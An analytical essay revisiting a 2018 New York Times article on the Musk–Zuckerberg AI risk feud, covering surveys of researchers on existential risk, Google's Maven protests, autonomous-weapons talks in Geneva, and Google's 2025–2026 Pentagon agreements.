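Metz summarized Musk's fear as being that machines smarter than humans "could turn against us", then referred to "The Terminator" and two other films. People who took the risk seriously had been trying to correct this picture for years. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, explained that the fear was of a machine wiping out humanity as a side effect of something else, not of one that would "wake up" and want to kill everyone. It also predicted that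 human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, and argued for starting safety research early because the work might take decades. The boat race illustrates the worry about side effects much better than "The Terminator" does, but Metz didn't explain the connection.

Near the end Metz judged that technology leaders and scientists might mock Musk but "seem to be moving toward his point of view". He had three pieces of evidence:

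- A group at Google was studying how to fool AI systems into seeing things that weren't there.
- Researchers were warning about realistic fake images and video.
- DeepMind and OpenAI both had AI safety groups.

Google's work concerned unreliable systems and the warnings about fakes concerned misuse, so neither has much to do with superintelligence. The safety groups are more relevant, but Musk had helped to found OpenAI, so its group is hardly evidence that he had won others over. Metz was right to report that the industry was taking the risks of AI more seriously in 2018, but he had much less evidence that it was coming to share Musk's fear of superintelligence.

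### Was it a fringe argument?

The dispute over what AI researchers believed was already several years old. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted sceptics such as Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said that most people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". In response, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed prominent AI scientists who had warned about superintelligence. Ng's remark slightly missed the point, because a machine could pursue the wrong goal without being conscious.

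Etzioni had tried to measure how common views were among researchers, which lists of names can't do. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his single question to 193 of its Fellows, who are senior figures in the field, in March 2016. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

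Etzioni took this to mean that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he had never asked the experts about a threat. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", even though he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. He and Dafoe added that the same data could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

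Their reply seems right about what Etzioni's survey could show, but their own figure was weak evidence. They cited a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Only 29 of those researchers had responded, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. Etzioni answered in November 2016 that the two sides seemed to agree on three things: people should avoid personal attacks, scientists should judge claims about AI's risks by data, and the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work.

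The best evidence available to Metz in June 2018 came from the survey by Grace and colleagues. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could contact who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. The invitation didn't mention what the survey was about. The questions closest to Etzioni's claim concerned an argument by Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous:

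- 70% said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% put it among the most important in the field.
- 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% thought it more valuable.
- 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and about 12% wanted less.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have a long-run effect as bad as human extinction.

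Most AI scientists in the survey thought the problem was real, so Etzioni was wrong if he meant that they dismissed it, but he was close to right if he meant that few considered it urgent. Slate Star Codex read the survey in much the same way. Metz quoted Dafoe, who co-authored the survey and could have given him these numbers, but the Times printed Etzioni's claim without any.

The survey had its own ties to the worried side. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar meeting, helped fund the survey, and three of its five authors were affiliated with Bostrom's institute. These ties are a reason to check the wording and the sample, but they don't explain why 63% of respondents thought there were better things to work on.

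Later surveys have found more concern, though their results differ. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who were asked in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while another 4% named alignment and control and about 11% named malicious use.

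These results are compatible, since a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster some day and still worry most about fraud this year. But the two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Grace, in *FAQ*, points out that about 15% of the people she contacted took part, against 4% for the other survey. (O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started.) She also found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that a few people already worried about AI produced the result. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace's team had left out the main conferences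 on AI ethics.

Researchers still disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of the risk that run from 99% down to LeCun's, effectively zero. But the worry can no longer believably be called "fringe". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who build these systems but are not a representative sample, warn that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" them.

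### Objections to the feud

Two days after the article appeared, the technology entrepreneur Daniel Berninger complained about it on a mailing list. In *NYTimes*, Berninger (2018) argued that Musk and Zuckerberg were on the same side, because both believed that computers would surpass humans. He thought the real debate was whether this would ever happen, and he was sure it wouldn't. He argued that more processing power would not bring software to life, just as evolution "does not turn rocks into birds". Orban (2018), in *Re NYTimes*, replied that evolution had done exactly that, given four billion years.

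Orban won that exchange, but Berninger's complaint about the frame has some merit. A quarter of the Fellows in Etzioni's survey had answered "never", and a story about Musk against Zuckerberg has no obvious place for them. But Berninger overstated how much Musk and Zuckerberg agree. In the article, Zuckerberg talks about self-driving cars and health care and never says whether he expects superintelligence.

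The most common view in the 2016 survey, that the problem is real but can wait, was also missing from the feud. Hassabis came closest to it, but he did not want to wait. He told Metz that the threat was not here yet and that people should use the calm "to prepare for when things get serious". Metz ended the article with Hassabis's position, which was more careful than Zuckerberg's or Musk's.

There is still a reasonable case for the frame. The quarrel was real, and Musk's beliefs had led him to fund the Future of Life Institute and help create OpenAI. The Times also had some basis for the connection with weapons, since Musk had signed the 2017 letter against autonomous weapons and Google's managers had worried that the public would link Maven to his warnings. An article about the median answers of 352 researchers would have been more accurate but would have had far fewer readers.

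Those readers' reactions to the article are unknown. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe happened to survey 2,000 American adults from June 6 to 14, for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management. More respondents expected harm than benefit from machines that could outperform people at most jobs, and 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. The survey can't show whether the article had any effect, because some people answered before it came out and some after, and there was no matching earlier survey to compare their answers with.

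## From July 2018 to 2026: what became of the story

On July 18, 2018, less than six weeks after the "killer robots" headline, Musk signed a Future of Life Institute pledge to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of autonomous weapons. Hassabis also signed, as did DeepMind as an organisation. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals. The totals later reached 244 and 3,187, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*.

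The 2017 letter had asked the United Nations to act, whereas the new signatories made a promise about their own work. But Conn pointed out that the promise did not cover drones under human control, so an engineer could have signed it and kept working on Maven.

### Deadlock in Geneva

The signatories hoped to encourage governments to agree on a ban, and UN talks on the subject resumed in Geneva that August. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members had already agreed to limit landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a measure that all the others support.

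*U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018) describes a meeting at which about two dozen countries, including China, wanted a binding ban on the use of autonomous weapons. A group led by France and Germany preferred a political declaration that people must keep control over lethal force. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea rejected both ideas, and the meeting could only recommend more talks. Joshua Dorosin, a State Department lawyer, said it was "premature" to negotiate even a code of conduct.

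Klare thought that the Americans disliked any limit on their freedom of action and that they believed they needed to lead in AI to compete with China and Russia. Three days before Dorosin spoke, the Times had published evidence of the second motive in *Artificial Intelligence Is Now a Pentagon Priority. Will Silicon Valley Help?*, in which Metz reported on a memo that Defense Secretary James Mattis had sent to President Trump in May. *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* (Edwards, 2018) reported that Mattis asked for a national AI strategy and a presidential commission. MeriTalk quoted his wish for a "whole of country effort". The Pentagon had also set up a joint AI center in June, ExecutiveGov noted, the same month Google announced it would leave Maven.

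A Pentagon strategy document from August, quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, described systems that "could independently select and attack targets with lethal force". This gives some support to the people who had called Maven a stepping stone, although the document described what was possible, not a decision to build it.

On October 19, the Times covered the stalled talks in Adam Satariano's article *Will There Be a Ban on Killer Robots?*. This time "killer robots" meant autonomous weapons. A month later, The New York Times Magazine (2018) reported that Russia, China and the United States were all developing such systems, and that Britain and Israel already had missiles and drones that could find and attack an enemy's radar without a human command at the moment of firing. The next UN meeting, in November, went no better, and the Future of Life Institute (2018) again blamed a handful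 of countries, including the United States and Russia.

### What tech workers did not know

Kate Conger, who had helped break the Maven story at Gizmodo, was working for the Times by the autumn. On October 7, 2018, the paper published *Tech Workers Now Want to Know*, her article with Metz about engineers at several companies who were asking what their work was for.

The Times's most striking case was Clarifai, a New York start-up that had also won a Maven contract. In 2017 eight engineers and researchers worked on the project in a room colleagues called "The Chamber of Secrets", with paper over the windows. Three people with knowledge of the project told the newspaper that even those eight did not fully understand what the project was. When staff asked, the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, described government work on "analytics" or "surveillance" that would "save lives". One engineer quit the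 project after a meeting where Defense Department officials spoke frankly about killing.

Clarifai disputed part of this. A spokesman said the company had briefed everyone at the start, that every team member had agreed to take part, and that two people who declined got other work. Both sides agree that at least one engineer left the project, but they disagree about how much the others knew. The three people who said the engineers knew too little spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

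At Google, the debate had shifted to China. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, learned from news reports that the company was developing a censored search engine for the Chinese market. He asked Jeff Dean whether his own work would contribute to censorship. According to Poulson, Dean replied that Google also complied with American surveillance requests and asked whether it should leave the United States in protest. Poulson quit the next day. Dean did not comment.

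Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, explained why such questions were hard to answer. She had helped maintain the systems that support nearly everything Google offers. One storage system serves Search, Maps and Gmail. An engineer who improves it cannot rule out helping a military customer, so a right to refuse military projects would not have settled Nolan's objection.

On October 8, Google told Bloomberg that it would not bid for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract it had been pursuing, because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and because it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. The missing certifications make it hard to know how much credit the protesters deserve, since Google might have had to stay out of at least part of the work anyway.

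### Google goes back to the Pentagon

The Pentagon gave JEDI to Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon replaced the contract with one that several companies could share. In November 2021 Wakabayashi and Conger reported in *Google Wants to Work With the Pentagon Again, Despite Employee Concerns* that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, had just met Pentagon officials to discuss a bid for part of the new contract.

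Google already had less contentious military work by then, helping the Air Force maintain aircraft and train pilots, and the Navy predict when ships and buildings would need repair. The new contract was harder to reconcile with the AI Principles because one of its aims was to support troops in combat, and confidentiality rules might keep Google from learning exactly how the military used its technology. Lucy Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University, predicted that with so much money at stake Google would probably break its commitment on weapons and surveillance. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

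The conflict inside Google grew as its cloud business sold AI that DeepMind had developed. TIME reported in 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind workers had signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they believed violated the company's own rules.

In February 2025, Google dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges from its AI Principles. It cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. But a promise to respect human rights leaves Google much more discretion than a ban on building weapons did.

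In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal running on Google's Gemini models. By June 2026, 1.5 million people were using it daily, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". A few days later the government named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

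Accounts differ on what the April agreement forbids. Nolan reported in Fortune that it states Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. EconoTimes, citing the BBC, described these as limits that the agreement imposes. Experts told Fortune that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

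If Bullock is right, the law is the only real limit, and it may allow more than people expect. Legal experts told Fortune that American agencies can already buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. The immediate danger from autonomous weapons seems smaller. One DeepMind researcher thought models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on a drone, and worried more that the terms would become normal before better models arrive.

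### Two protests compared

Google's employees objected again in 2026, but with much less success than in 2018. More than 600 of them publicly asked Pichai to reject the deal, and Google signed it within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 5,000 in the end | More than 600 before the signing, about 1,000 by early May |
| Resignations | About a dozen by June 1 | No published total; at least four by October |
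| Outcome | Google let the Maven contract lapse and published its AI Principles | Google kept the agreement |

The figure of 1,000 comes from one anonymous DeepMind researcher, so it is approximate. Alphabet's workforce had more than doubled since 2018, so the share of employees who signed fell more steeply than the number who signed.

Some of the people who left in 2026 were fairly prominent. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported that a Google director resigned in June. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, followed in July. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner described taking his case to Jeff Dean over lunch and proposing red lines for government contracts, and complained that nobody evaluated the proposal. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Google signed its deal anyway. Turner also reported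 that Hassabis insisted Google's AI Principles "haven't changed". That could be true of the principles in place since February 2025, but not of the ones Google published in 2018.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, left in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasted her with researchers who had quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Andreas Kirsch, who also left DeepMind that month, had both concerns, which Metz had to connect himself in 2018. Kirsch told the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), that Google's oversight was too weak both for classified military work and "to develop artificial superintelligence safely in the future".

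Employees and former employees gave several reasons why the 2026 protest achieved less:

- Layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing engineers have made workers easier to ignore. Laura Nolan made this point to Fortune.
- Google learned from Maven, she added, and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so organising is harder.
- Google barely mentioned the deal to its staff, and some did not know about it or about the letter.
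- Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that people feared retaliation.
- Young researchers are available to replace those who leave, as one current DeepMind employee pointed out.

These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from opponents of the deal, and they leave out the possibility that more of Google's employees now accept military work. A count of signatures doesn't show whether the employees who didn't sign agree with the company or are afraid to sign. DeepMind staff in Britain have instead tried to form what would be the first union at a leading AI lab, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

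Google's rivals had also changed the choice it faced. In 2018 Google could leave Maven and lose little. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms, and Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Fortune noted that Google could now argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

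Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company reviews every public-sector contract against its usage policies and AI Principles, and that employees have safe channels for raising concerns. Google does that review before it signs, but critics mainly object to what happens afterwards. Turner and Kirsch both said Google cannot veto how the Pentagon uses its AI, and Kirsch added that Google seems to see little of that use. If they are right, Brin's 2018 argument that the world is better off when militaries deal with a company like Google is weaker now, because it depends on Google having some influence.

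Outsiders can see more of these deals than of Google's work on Maven, whose records the Pentagon withheld. In September 2026 The Intercept published records of the military's dealings with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it had to sue to get (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

### Musk and Zuckerberg after the feud

The Times returned to the history of the quarrel in December 2023, a year after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed. The main scene in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) was Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, at a resort in Napa Valley, where he argued with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best one won. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Page called him a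 "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and the two soon stopped speaking. The article left out the 2014 dinner at Zuckerberg's house.

Page is a better opponent for Musk than Zuckerberg was, because he expected superintelligence and welcomed it, so he and Musk were arguing about the same thing. Zuckerberg in 2017 had mostly defended AI by pointing to safer cars and better diagnoses. The article was also better sourced, with more than 80 people interviewed, including two guests at the party, whereas the account of Musk's dinner with Zuckerberg had depended on LeCun.

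Zuckerberg appears in the 2023 article as a bidder for DeepMind. Its founders set two conditions for a sale: nobody could use their technology for military purposes, and an independent board had to oversee any AI that could do whatever a human brain can. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but refused the conditions, and Google bought the company for $650 million. For anyone at DeepMind who remembered those terms, the 2026 agreement reversed a promise older than Google's AI Principles.

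The article also gave a more complicated account of Musk. In 2018 Metz had presented him as someone who helped create OpenAI because of his fears about AI. Four people now told the Times that in late 2017 Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI, make it commercial and join it to Tesla, and that he quit when the others resisted. Metz and his colleagues wrote that, paradoxically, the people most worried about AI were among those most determined to build it. The story was now about rivals who all wanted control, rather than a dispute between people who worried about AI and people who didn't.

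Musk's later career fits the paradox. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and he founded xAI the same year. In 2026 xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms, and on August 31 its Grok model and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). These terms do not by themselves break Musk's 2018 pledge, because the Pentagon may never use Grok in an autonomous weapon, but they appear to leave that choice to the Pentagon.

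In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who had shown Metz the boat race in 2017 and now runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call. Musk could fairly say that a person can build AI and still want everyone to slow down, because one company stopping alone would achieve little, but every company in the race can make the same argument.

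Zuckerberg changed more. In June 2025 he reorganised Meta, formerly Facebook, around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a public letter that July, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone a version of their own. He had once accused people who warned about AI of being irresponsible. In the letter he still stressed the benefits, as he had in 2017, but he also warned of "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He does not seem to have joined Musk and the others in backing the September call.

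### Maven at war

Maven continued after Google's involvement ended and grew into a system that helps the military strike targets. The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies its software. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

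The cause of that strike is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model when the strike happened. Amodei told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in it.

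If the officials are right, people approved the Minab strike on the basis of bad information, so it was not an autonomous attack. That is closer to what Whittaker and other critics of Maven feared in 2018 than to anything in the Musk and Zuckerberg feud. The strike would also fall outside the 2018 pledge and most of the proposed treaties.

Autonomous weapons may have arrived too. In June 2026 Slashdot carried a report that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States, which in 2018 had considered even a code of conduct premature, proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and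 Russia again resisted binding rules. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.
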